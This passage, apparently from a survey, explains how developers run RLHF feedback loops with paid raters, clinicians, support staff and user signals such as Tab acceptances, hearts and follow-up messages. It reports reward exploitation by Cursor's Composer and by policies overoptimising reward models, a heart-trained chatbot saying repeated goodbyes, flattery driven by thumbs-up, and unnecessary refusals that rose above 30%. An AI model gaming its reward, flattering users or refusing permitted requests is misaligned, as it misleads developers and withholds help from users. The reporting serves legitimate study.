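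The margin raised average accuracy on helpfulness only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%. Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because it had seen the benefit shrink as the data grew.

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each new batch of Llama 2 data as a test set, so its tests covered both recent and older answers.

In each round, Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all the available comparisons except close pairs, but used mainly the most recent batches for DPO. It favoured the newest pairs for DPO because they came from the best models of the previous rounds, and so were more like what the policy in training would write. Old pairs are less of a problem for a reward model, which has to recognise bad answers as well as good ones.

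### Retraining the policy

Like Anthropic, Meta trained each new RLHF version of Llama 2 from the base model rather than from the previous version. The characters started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 checkpoint. These loops carry forward comparisons, as well as answers that earlier versions wrote.

Developers do this mainly through rejection sampling, fine-tuning the next model on the answers selected by best-of-$n$ sampling. For Llama 3, $n$ was usually between 10 and 30. For Llama 2, Meta used only rejection sampling until the fourth RLHF version, after which it added PPO. Meta generated the samples with only the largest Llama 2 model and trained the smaller ones on its best answers.

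Meta trained the third version only on the best answers from the second, and it became worse at some things, such as writing poems that rhyme. A loop that trains each version only on answers from the previous one can lose skills that those answers don't cover. For later versions, Meta pooled the best answers from all the earlier ones. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but they give no figures.

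Meta trained each version of the characters in three stages. It fine-tuned on a mixture that included answers newly selected by rejection sampling, applied a small amount of DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems, and then used reinforcement learning against the reward model. Larger models with 405 billion parameters, which Meta never released to users, also wrote candidate answers for the rejection sampling.

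Meta wanted hard prompts for reinforcement learning. The usual method is to choose prompts where the model's replies get the lowest average score. But longer conversations got lower scores regardless of quality, so this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic chats. Meta switched to prompts where several replies to the same message received widely different scores, suggesting that the model could do well on them but didn't do so reliably.

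Training time need not slow a weekly loop much. For the largest Llama 2 model, each PPO step took about 330 seconds and a run took 200 to 400 steps, or about 18 to 37 hours.

### Testing, and back to the raters

Meta made five RLHF versions of Llama 2 from 14 weekly batches of human judgments, so judgments arrived more often than major new versions. At each stage, it used scores from the latest reward model to narrow down the candidates, and used human evaluation only for major versions. To guard against overoptimisation, it also checked the candidates with a second reward model it had trained on public data.

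As a last check, the old and new versions both wrote answers for the next batch of comparisons. Touvron and colleagues describe this as a comparison "for free" because raters were going to compare pairs anyway. Each rater's choice tested the new version and also supplied training data for the next one.

Before the public launch of its characters, Meta had raters chat with two versions side by side. At each turn the software continued the conversation with one of the two replies at random, whichever the rater had preferred, so that neither model could steer the chat to its own advantage. New versions won between 50.2% and 52.5% of these comparisons against their predecessors. That sounds like nothing. But against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that served as a fixed opponent, the win rate rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, four equal steps would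 produce that rise if each version beat the last 52.3% of the time, which is near the top of the range that Meta measured. Gains that raters can barely detect in one round can add up over several. (Whether they add up to more than the same effort spent on one big batch is a separate question.)

Developers also use test results to decide what data to collect in the next round. Users who wrote to Meta's characters in Hindi often got replies in English, partly because the reward model favoured English replies even to Hindi prompts. Meta built training examples from the failures and collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Unnecessary refusals were harder to fix. On Meta's internal test conversations, they rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6 and were still around 20% in version 15.

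### Human judgments beside automatic checks

For some tasks, developers no longer need people to score answers. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that such a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, whereas a reward model has errors that the policy can exploit. The paper advises making a task checkable by a program if at all possible, but concedes that this mostly can't be done for open-ended helpfulness.

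The shop would have to use both programs and human raters. A program can check whether an answer quotes the right refund period, but not whether it would calm down a customer whose wedding present arrived broken.

Rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes, are now a third source between these two. A rubric is an explicit list of criteria for a good answer. An AI judge assesses the answer against each criterion, and the developer combines the results into one score. Rubrics extend automatic scoring to open-ended tasks, but the training then depends heavily on the judge.

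Human feedback is still in use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) calls RLHF the standard recipe for training language models after pretraining, and treats checkable rewards as an exception for fields with definite right answers. But this is a researcher's summary of the field and doesn't measure what the leading companies do.

How much developers rely on paid raters depends on the task. For Meta's AI characters, preferences from trained raters were the primary reward, because no program can check whether a conversation is engaging.

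ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers and phones by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. People do most of their work before reinforcement learning begins. A rater gets a task on a virtual computer, and at each step the latest model proposes actions along with its reasoning. The rater accepts one or substitutes a better thought and action, then sees the result on the screen. ByteDance had previously asked people to correct recordings of failed attempts. With the live method, raters catch mistakes as the model makes them, and their corrections apply to situations the current model actually got into. ByteDance periodically replaces both the model and the pool of tasks, so the corrections keep up with the agent's current weaknesses.

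ByteDance also collected demonstrations by installing recording software on raters' own computers and having them think aloud as they worked. An earlier attempt to add the reasoning afterwards had failed because people could not reconstruct what they had been thinking. Some raters were experts, and others were novices, chosen so that their trial and error would show how a person copes with an unfamiliar program.

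Reinforcement learning then used automatic rewards. Scripts read the scores in games, and an AI judge checked answers to research questions against known answers. General tasks on websites had no known answers, so UI-TARS-2 itself judged whether an attempt had succeeded, after extra training on annotated examples. People therefore did not score the attempts directly, but they helped shape both the agent and its judge.

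### Experts as raters

Ordinary raters can judge whether an answer is clear or polite, but they are less qualified to judge how a chatbot should respond to somebody with delusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company recruited more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each did one or more of four tasks: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, and advising on the general approach.

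OpenAI describes the work as a cycle in which it defines possible harms, measures them, reviews the definitions with outside experts, changes the model and the product, then measures again and repeats where necessary. The cycle relies on detailed guides to what good and bad responses look like in each kind of conversation. OpenAI uses these guides both to teach the model and to track its behaviour. A clinician can therefore influence training without labelling much data, because a change to a guide can affect every answer assessed with it.

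OpenAI released the resulting update on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Clinicians then compared the new model with older ones on more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o on severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance on the chatbot. The clinicians did not always agree about which responses were undesirable.

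These ratings are good evidence that the new model was better than GPT-4o, but weaker evidence that the clinicians' work helped, because GPT-4o was an older model and much else had changed since. OpenAI's automated tests compared the new model with a more recent one, the version of GPT-5 from that August. The share of responses that met OpenAI's guidelines rose from 27% to 92% on severe symptoms, from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance. But those tests measure agreement with the same guidelines that OpenAI used to teach the model.

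The collaboration continued with an update, described in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), for cases where danger becomes clear only gradually, sometimes over several conversations. Clinicians helped decide when the system should write a short safety note about an earlier conversation, how much of the past it should consider, and for how long. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the safety notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, but OpenAI doesn't say whether people or models gave those scores.

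OpenAI also doesn't say how many of the clinicians' ideal responses or ratings went into training in either year, and the 2026 post doesn't give the number of experts. It is therefore unclear whether this was a feedback loop in the strict sense, with the model learning from people's judgments of its own outputs, or whether the clinicians mainly wrote the rules and checked the results. *CharacterFlywheel* is much more open about its methods, but its account of annotation doesn't give the number of raters or comparisons. In 2023, Meta published how many comparisons it had collected each week for Llama 2. For these newer systems, outsiders can learn what kinds of judgments people made, but not how much of the training depended on them.

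## How can a loop learn from people using the product?

Unlike paid raters, most people using a product never rate the model's replies. But they accept or ignore suggestions, keep or undo edits, complain, rephrase, buy things and leave. To learn from these actions, a developer has to turn each one into a number that training can increase.

The developer can choose the reward for each kind of user reaction. *NaRLE* (2021) describes a system that gave its model a reward of +1 when a user's reaction showed positive emotion, −1 when it showed negative emotion, and 0 otherwise. A developer can also train a model to predict users' reactions, much as a reward model predicts raters' choices, or have a language model work out what the user's next message implies about the last reply.

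How well a loop learns from users depends on the signal they give. Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor, handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject every suggestion it shows (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Most signals are much rarer. Users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). An assistant for NVIDIA's staff got 495 thumbs-down in three months (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive Data Flywheel*). At about 2,000 questions a week, that is roughly 2%. Purchases are more reliable than reactions but also sparse, and they come late, so it is hard to tell which reply led to the sale. Zhang, Mao and colleagues faced this problem at the Chinese retailer JD.com (2026, *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*).

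| Signal | How common | When it arrives | Main source of noise | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a code suggestion | Every suggestion shown | Within seconds | Users ignore some good suggestions | Favours code that looks right at a glance |
| Keeping an agent's edit | Every edit | Within about an hour | Users keep some flawed code | Ignores faults that appear later |
| Heart or thumbs-up | Rare | Often at the end of a chat | Most good replies get neither | Favours warm goodbyes |
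| Thumbs-down | Rare | Soon after the reply | Users seldom explain it properly | Comes only from dissatisfied users |
| The user's next message | Common in long chats | Next turn | It may have nothing to do with the last reply | Includes praise for harmful answers |
| Purchase | Few conversations | At the end or later | Many replies share one outcome | Shows little about why other shoppers left |

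### A verdict on every suggestion

Tab tries to predict a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Too many bad suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jackson and colleagues' example reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

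$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is above 0 only when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The same method works for any threshold $t$, with rewards of $1-t$ and $-t$. Cursor's real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

A simpler way to hide bad suggestions is to put a filter in front of the model. GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, had one in 2022. It calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to train Tab not to make bad suggestions, because the model has already learned far more about the code than 11 features can express.

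Cursor did this with a policy gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning in which the direction of each update is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|s)}\left[ R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $J$ its average reward, $s$ the state of the user's code, $a$ the suggestion (or the decision to show nothing) and $R$ the reward. In words, training finds the change in parameters that would make each suggestion more likely, multiplies that change by the suggestion's reward, and averages the results. The average must weight each suggestion by how often the current model makes it.

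Suppose in some situation the model proposes edit A nine times out of ten and edit B once. After an update, it proposes them equally often. The old log contains nine As for every B, so averaging over it gives the right update direction for the old model but not for the new one. Reweighting the log, as Ackermann and colleagues did with old comparisons, can correct the proportions but can't supply users' reactions to edits the old model never proposed.

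To get new reactions, Cursor has to release the new model to users. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. That allows at least 12 steps a day, while most developers release a new model every few months.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of coding, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all of the reduction came from suggestions they would have rejected. This is clear progress toward Cursor's goal, but it doesn't show how much the quick releases mattered, because Cursor didn't report a comparison with a model trained in the same way on older logs.

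RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of the method. Its software records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Each request gets only one suggestion, so the team couldn't use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They used a version of PPO instead. They also had too few users, so an AI judge supplied the training scores. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 on a code completion test, slightly above a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This shows that the training method works with a single score per request, but the experiment didn't test whether people's keystrokes are a good source of scores.

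### Longer tasks and slower feedback

Cursor extended the approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the agent is much harder. Training on real use avoids having to simulate that person.

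The cycle, as Cursor described it in March 2026, takes about five hours:

1. The current checkpoint serves users, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
4. It runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
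5. If the results are good, the new version goes live and the cycle starts again.

The cycle is so short that nearly all the data come from the version in training. Even with these data, the rewards are so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to see any progress. Older data would also make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But the two changes in user behaviour are small, and Cursor doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error. Part of Composer's reward comes from its edits, so the test partly measures what the training rewarded. Composer also found ways to exploit that reward.

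Most users react within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects this to change as agents work for hours in the background. Users will react less often, but each reaction will be more informative because they will be judging a finished piece of work instead of one edit. A five-hour cycle may then be too short to collect enough reactions.

### Hearts and thumbs

A chatbot rarely gets a signal as clear as a press of the Tab key. Han and colleagues wanted one for Meta AI that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret, and related to whether people keep using the product. They compared users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active in days 8 to 14. Users whose share of messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower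 odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

Meta chose hearts as the signal and trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get one. Only one message in a thousand gets a heart, so Meta raised the share of such messages in the training data to 10%. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. However, Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts.

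The researchers then did exactly that, mixing the predicted chance of a heart with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

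Only 0.1% of messages received a heart to begin with, so a 28% rise means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The replies became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often send a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

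Another Meta team was more cautious about this kind of reward. *CharacterFlywheel* describes the team's work on AI characters, in which it tried five signals: whether the user continued the conversation within 10 minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. The team trained models to predict most of these signals, but kept only the predictions of whether the user would continue or give a thumbs-up, because these performed consistently. In a small study, these two predictions also tended to agree with the reward model trained on paid raters' preferences.

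The team used even those two only to help select data, adding them to the scores that ranked candidate replies in rejection sampling, and judged them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer rather than to the useful clarifying question before it, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also gave thumbs-up at the end of chats, where flattery is common. A related bias was behind the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The share of positive reactions varied so much between kinds of conversation that the predictor could do well just by recognising the kind, such as romantic role-play. It also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation, which the latest reply hadn't caused.

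Selecting data limits the damage because an existing model wrote every chosen reply and the main reward model also scored it. This doesn't prevent the damage completely. Han and colleagues also trained by picking the best of four replies, but they repeated this for around 10,000 steps, which was enough to produce the goodbyes.

With only a few hundred reactions, a developer may do better to read them than to train on them directly. Shukla and colleagues went through NVIDIA's 495 thumbs-down to work out what had gone wrong, and found that in 26 cases the assistant had sent the question to the wrong specialised component. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. In a sample of 250, about 3% of the failures came from bad rephrasing of the question. The team generated 5,000 synthetic examples from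 the rephrasing failures and fine-tuned that step on them, which improved its accuracy by 3.7%. It also replaced the 70-billion-parameter model that directed questions with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter one, which was 96% accurate and cut that step's latency by 70%.

### Support staff who label as they work

Airbnb found a way to get detailed judgments from people who use a model every day. Its customer support staff use a system that searches the company's documents and drafts replies. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, added labelling to this work. For each case, the system shows a member of staff two possible replies, and they make four kinds of annotation:

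- which reply is better, and by how much
- whether they would use it, and why
- whether each document behind the reply is relevant
- what information is missing, such as a policy the system failed to find

The pilot involved 40 staff who answered US customers by message and had hours to reply. They annotated more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 a day each, and Airbnb reports that they stayed as productive as colleagues who did no labelling. At that rate, the 40 staff would need less than three weeks to label the whole dataset. Under the company's previous method, which used spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, each model update took three months. The new system cut this to weeks.

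Human experts and a language model checked the annotations for conflicts with what the staff member had sent the customer. Marking a policy as irrelevant and then quoting it, for example, counts as a conflict. Agreement was higher than with the old offline method on all three kinds of annotation that both methods collected, rising from 63.5% to 83.2% for preferences, from 72.1% to 77.5% for decisions to use a reply, and from 43.6% to 92.3% for the relevance of documents.

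Airbnb then trained its models on each set of annotations:

| Measure | Before | Offline annotations | Annotations made at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Relevant documents among the top 8 | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources staff cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

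In direct comparisons, people preferred the new system's replies 60% of the time and the original's 33%. Staff also used its suggestions 4.5% more often.

The offline annotations achieved between 41% and 70% of the total improvement, depending on the measure. The remaining advantage of the annotations made at work is hard to interpret, partly because the test cases were the latest tenth of those annotations and so resembled them more than the offline ones. A language model had also filtered the annotations made at work, removing 14.3% of the examples for document search and 34.5% of those for writing replies. When Airbnb switched this filter off, they scored the same as the offline annotations on the two search measures (67.0% and 39.4%) and the citation measure (0.112). On these measures, filtering may matter more than where and when people made the judgments.

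Airbnb tested timing separately, because staff in a live chat can't keep a customer waiting while they fill in forms. In about 2,000 cases, staff used the same tool either during or after the conversation. Timing made almost no difference to the first three kinds of annotation. For missing information, agreement was 76.5% with immediate annotation and 63.9% with delayed annotation, perhaps because people forget what they had to look up. Most of this gap came from the language model's checks, as human reviewers alone found agreement of 76.8% and 70.3%.

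Airbnb recommends that staff note missing information immediately if the customer can wait, and leave everything else until later. In the timing test, agreement on the relevance of documents was about 95% even when staff annotated afterwards, so annotating immediately can't explain the large improvement over the offline method. The improvement more likely came from the better tool and from using annotators who had handled the case. Agreement on preferences was only about 67% in the same test, not far above the offline 63.5%, so the pilot's 83.2% may not be typical.

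Airbnb also compared ways of using the data. Training only on replies that staff had marked as better or significantly better raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When Airbnb also required that staff had chosen to use the reply, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score 0.137. Data on which replies people use can thus correct for problems caused by training on their preferences alone. Mixing old and new annotations improved the precision of document search by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones, compared with using new annotations alone. Smaller models gained most, with helpfulness rising from 0.379 to 0.606 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for one with 70 billion.

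The method still takes time. The median times for the four annotations add up to just under six minutes a case, or about an hour a day at 11 cases. The averages add up to almost 16 minutes a case because some annotations took very long. Zhao and colleagues worry about fatigue over longer periods, and their short pilot covered only English. But the online shop could easily copy the idea, since its support staff already know the refund rules and could pick between two drafts while answering customers.

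### Learning from the next message

Chatbot users point out mistakes, ask for shorter answers and repeat instructions that the model ignored. A developer can try to learn from these replies if the users have consented to this use of their conversations.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the fact that a model can often correct itself once it has seen the user's complaint. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers with a whole sentence, and the user objects. The researchers show the model this objection in advance and calculate how likely it would then have been to write each token of its original answer. For token $y_i$ of an answer to prompt $x$, with follow-up message $o$, the training signal is

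$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. The signal is negative for tokens that the objection makes less likely, such as the unwanted words after "yes", and training reduces their probability. If the next message is about something else entirely, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing from it. This needs no ratings and no separate reward model.

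The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT models. They used a subset that another team had selected for signs of feedback. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and four other scores rose by 0.8 to 2.5 points. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the win rate rose only to 50.7% and the score for hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly. The method also adapted to individual preferences within a few hundred messages, but a language model simulated the user in that test. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method has no way to separate reasonable corrections from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

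JD.com combines this idea with purchase data. Zhang and colleagues first use reinforcement learning on conversations that ended in a sale, with a reward based on where the purchased product appears in the model's list of recommendations. The reward is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third, about 0.29 for tenth and 0 if the product isn't in the top ten. A language model then sorts customers' next messages into criticism, requirements the assistant should have inferred, plain rejection, comparisons between products, and changes of subject, which are discarded. The shopping model learns from the remaining messages by imitating a copy of itself that is given the customer's reaction. The purchase shows which product was right, and the messages can show what was wrong with the other suggestions, even in conversations that never led to a sale. In tests on JD.com's logs, the combination improved both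 recommendations and replies.

Other results are less encouraging. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. Nearly all of it was negative, and some users praised a model for answering requests that it should have refused. When GPT-4o-mini labelled messages in full conversations as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, it was right only 55% of the time.

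They then tested whether such feedback improves a model. These are their results for Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with training data from WildChat:

| Training | MT-Bench (simpler questions) | WildBench (harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage praised replies, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Its answers to requests where users had criticised the reply | 6.38 | 28.0 |
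| The same, but GPT-4o-mini also saw the criticism | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the users' criticism gave the best result on simple questions but the worst on the harder WildBench questions, where the trained model did worse than with no training. Copying a stronger model helped on WildBench, but the users' feedback did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those instructions less closely.

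These findings don't rule out the more modest gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues reported using newer models and a method that adjusts individual tokens. But both teams trained their models on reactions to other, older models, and neither ran a feedback loop.

User reactions can be especially misleading when a model refuses a request. *WildReward* (2026) builds a reward model from about 186,000 real exchanges, sorted by how satisfied the user seemed. Users often reacted badly even to correct refusals, so the project treats negative reactions in those cases as noise. Meta's heart predictor had the same bias against valid refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on their separate safety reward to handle the problem.

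### When users thank a model that failed

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when errors in reading users' reactions accumulate over many rounds. A small model (0.6 billion parameters) did 30 tasks a day in a simulated shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Before training, it scored 13 out of 100 on test tasks. Its score reached 62 within a week and stayed there when the judge knew the true outcome. When the model judged its own work, its score rose to 55 in a week but fell to 27 by day 14.

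Kongsilp also tried using a second, fixed model to judge each attempt from the user's reaction. The simulated users behaved fairly realistically, and some were polite about failures. One asked for loafers in a certain size, got nothing, thanked the model warmly for trying and left. The judge gave that attempt the top score. Three of the five runs collapsed to between 0 and 3 points after the first night, each because the judge made one to three such mistakes.

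An improved judge first checked whether the user's reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if it wasn't. It misclassified only 1% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached by training on true outcomes. By day 60, the scores of those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although their training examples were still mostly real successes. The strict judge accepted so few attempts that the model had too little to learn from.

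A model this small, training on a handful of examples a night, is much more fragile than Composer with its billions of tokens. The data from a large product would average out random errors, such as a few misread thank-yous, but not systematic ones. In a second experiment, the model worked in customer service, where the simulated customers couldn't see whether it had really changed their booking or order. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model.

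The online shop would have this problem with refunds. If its assistant tells a customer the money will arrive in three days, the customer gives a thumbs-up and only later finds out that the shop takes ten. No amount of such feedback would teach the model the right answer. The shop would have to wait for the customer's second message, or check the stated time against its own payment records, before counting the thumbs-up as a success.

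## Is repeated collection better than labelling once?

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) says that most projects that train on human preferences still collect them once, on outputs from fixed models, and argues that this wastes expensive feedback. That seems likely, since reward models lose accuracy as the policy changes. But it is hard to show that repeated collection works better than collecting once with the same amount of labelling.

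A developer who runs four rounds of collection usually ends up with more human judgments, newer software and more practice than one who runs a single round. Repeated rounds also train the model on new responses, which a reward model can score without human help. A fair test would give both approaches the same number of human judgments and the same training method, so that they differed only in which responses people judged.

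### Anthropic's equal-size experiment

Bai and colleagues first compared their weekly-updated assistant with one trained without the weekly data, and raters clearly preferred the newer assistant. But the newer assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings. For example, its reward model could process 2,048 tokens of a conversation instead of 1,024. So they ran another experiment without these advantages.

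They made two datasets, each with about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. One contained only comparisons of responses from their initial models. The other had about 15,000 comparisons from each of three stages: the initial models, the best-of-several responses, and the policies they retrained each week. They fitted a reward model to each dataset and trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using identical settings. Raters then compared snapshots of the two policies and clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture.

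This is the best evidence from human raters that newer judgments are worth more than the same number of old ones. But it comes from only one pair of training runs, and Bai and colleagues chart the raters' preference in Elo scores without stating a win rate. They also didn't test the later stages separately. The best-of-several responses need only a reward model and an unchanged policy, so much of the benefit could have come from a second batch of labels, without weekly retraining.

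Comparing datasets of equal size also favours repeated collection. The weekly policies were trained with reward models that had learned from the comparisons Anthropic already had, including about 96,000 on helpfulness from before the weekly phase. A developer who could collect only 44,000 comparisons in total could not have made such good policies to generate responses for the last 15,000. The experiment therefore shows which responses are most useful to judge once a developer has good policies, but not how best to collect 44,000 judgments from scratch.

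In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) used two rounds of human feedback to train an agent to build towers on request in a simulated 3D house. People gave the agent instructions in 55,000 episodes, and raters marked moments when it made progress or went wrong. The team trained a reward model on these marks and used it to train a better agent, then collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent and repeated the process. Each round improved the agent, and after the second it scored better than people did at the same task. However, the team did not compare this result with an agent trained on 121,000 episodes collected with the first version, so the second improvement may have come simply from having more than twice as much data.

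### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Simulations allow many more runs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) replaced human judges with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done for a single round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the simulated judge picked the better answer in each pair, and a new reward model learned from those choices. Wolf and colleagues ran nearly every version of the loop eight times with different random seeds.

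The researchers mainly wanted to know what a loop should carry over from earlier rounds. They tried training the reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, on a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, and on all the comparisons so far. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, all three options kept the score positive at similar divergences, and training on all the comparisons gave the highest scores.

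The pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons by then. No run used 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, so the pooled model's lead may come partly from having more data. The options that kept the dataset at 1,000 comparisons are better evidence about timing, and they also clearly beat the first round. But as at Anthropic, they benefited from earlier labels not counted in that total, which had helped train the policies that wrote the later answers.

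Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models. They averaged the models' scores, used the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters to make a single model. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods was much better than using only the newest one. With the larger reward models, by round four, averaging the scores or using the lowest produced results close to those from pooling the data.

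Restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice of starting policy. A loop that continued from the latest policy kept that policy's flaws, and its responses became less varied, which left few differences for training to use. After such a policy overoptimised again in round two, its average true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four.

A compromise was to start partway between the previous round's starting point and its finished policy:

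$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\eta$ sets how much of the last round's training to keep. With $\eta = 0$ the loop always restarts from the original model, and with $\eta = 1$ it continues from the latest policy. With a value in between, performance improved steadily on average, but the runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover. Restarting avoids this problem because only data and reward models pass from one round to the next, but each round has to repeat all the policy training.

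Gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever Wolf and colleagues tried. They set the KL penalty very low, at 0.0001, and let training run far past peak quality. A developer who stopped earlier would have avoided the collapse in round one, so repeated collection's ability to prevent it matters less in practice than the charts suggest. But the best scores at a given distance from the starting policy also rose from round to round, which stopping early can't explain.

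### New responses without new judgments

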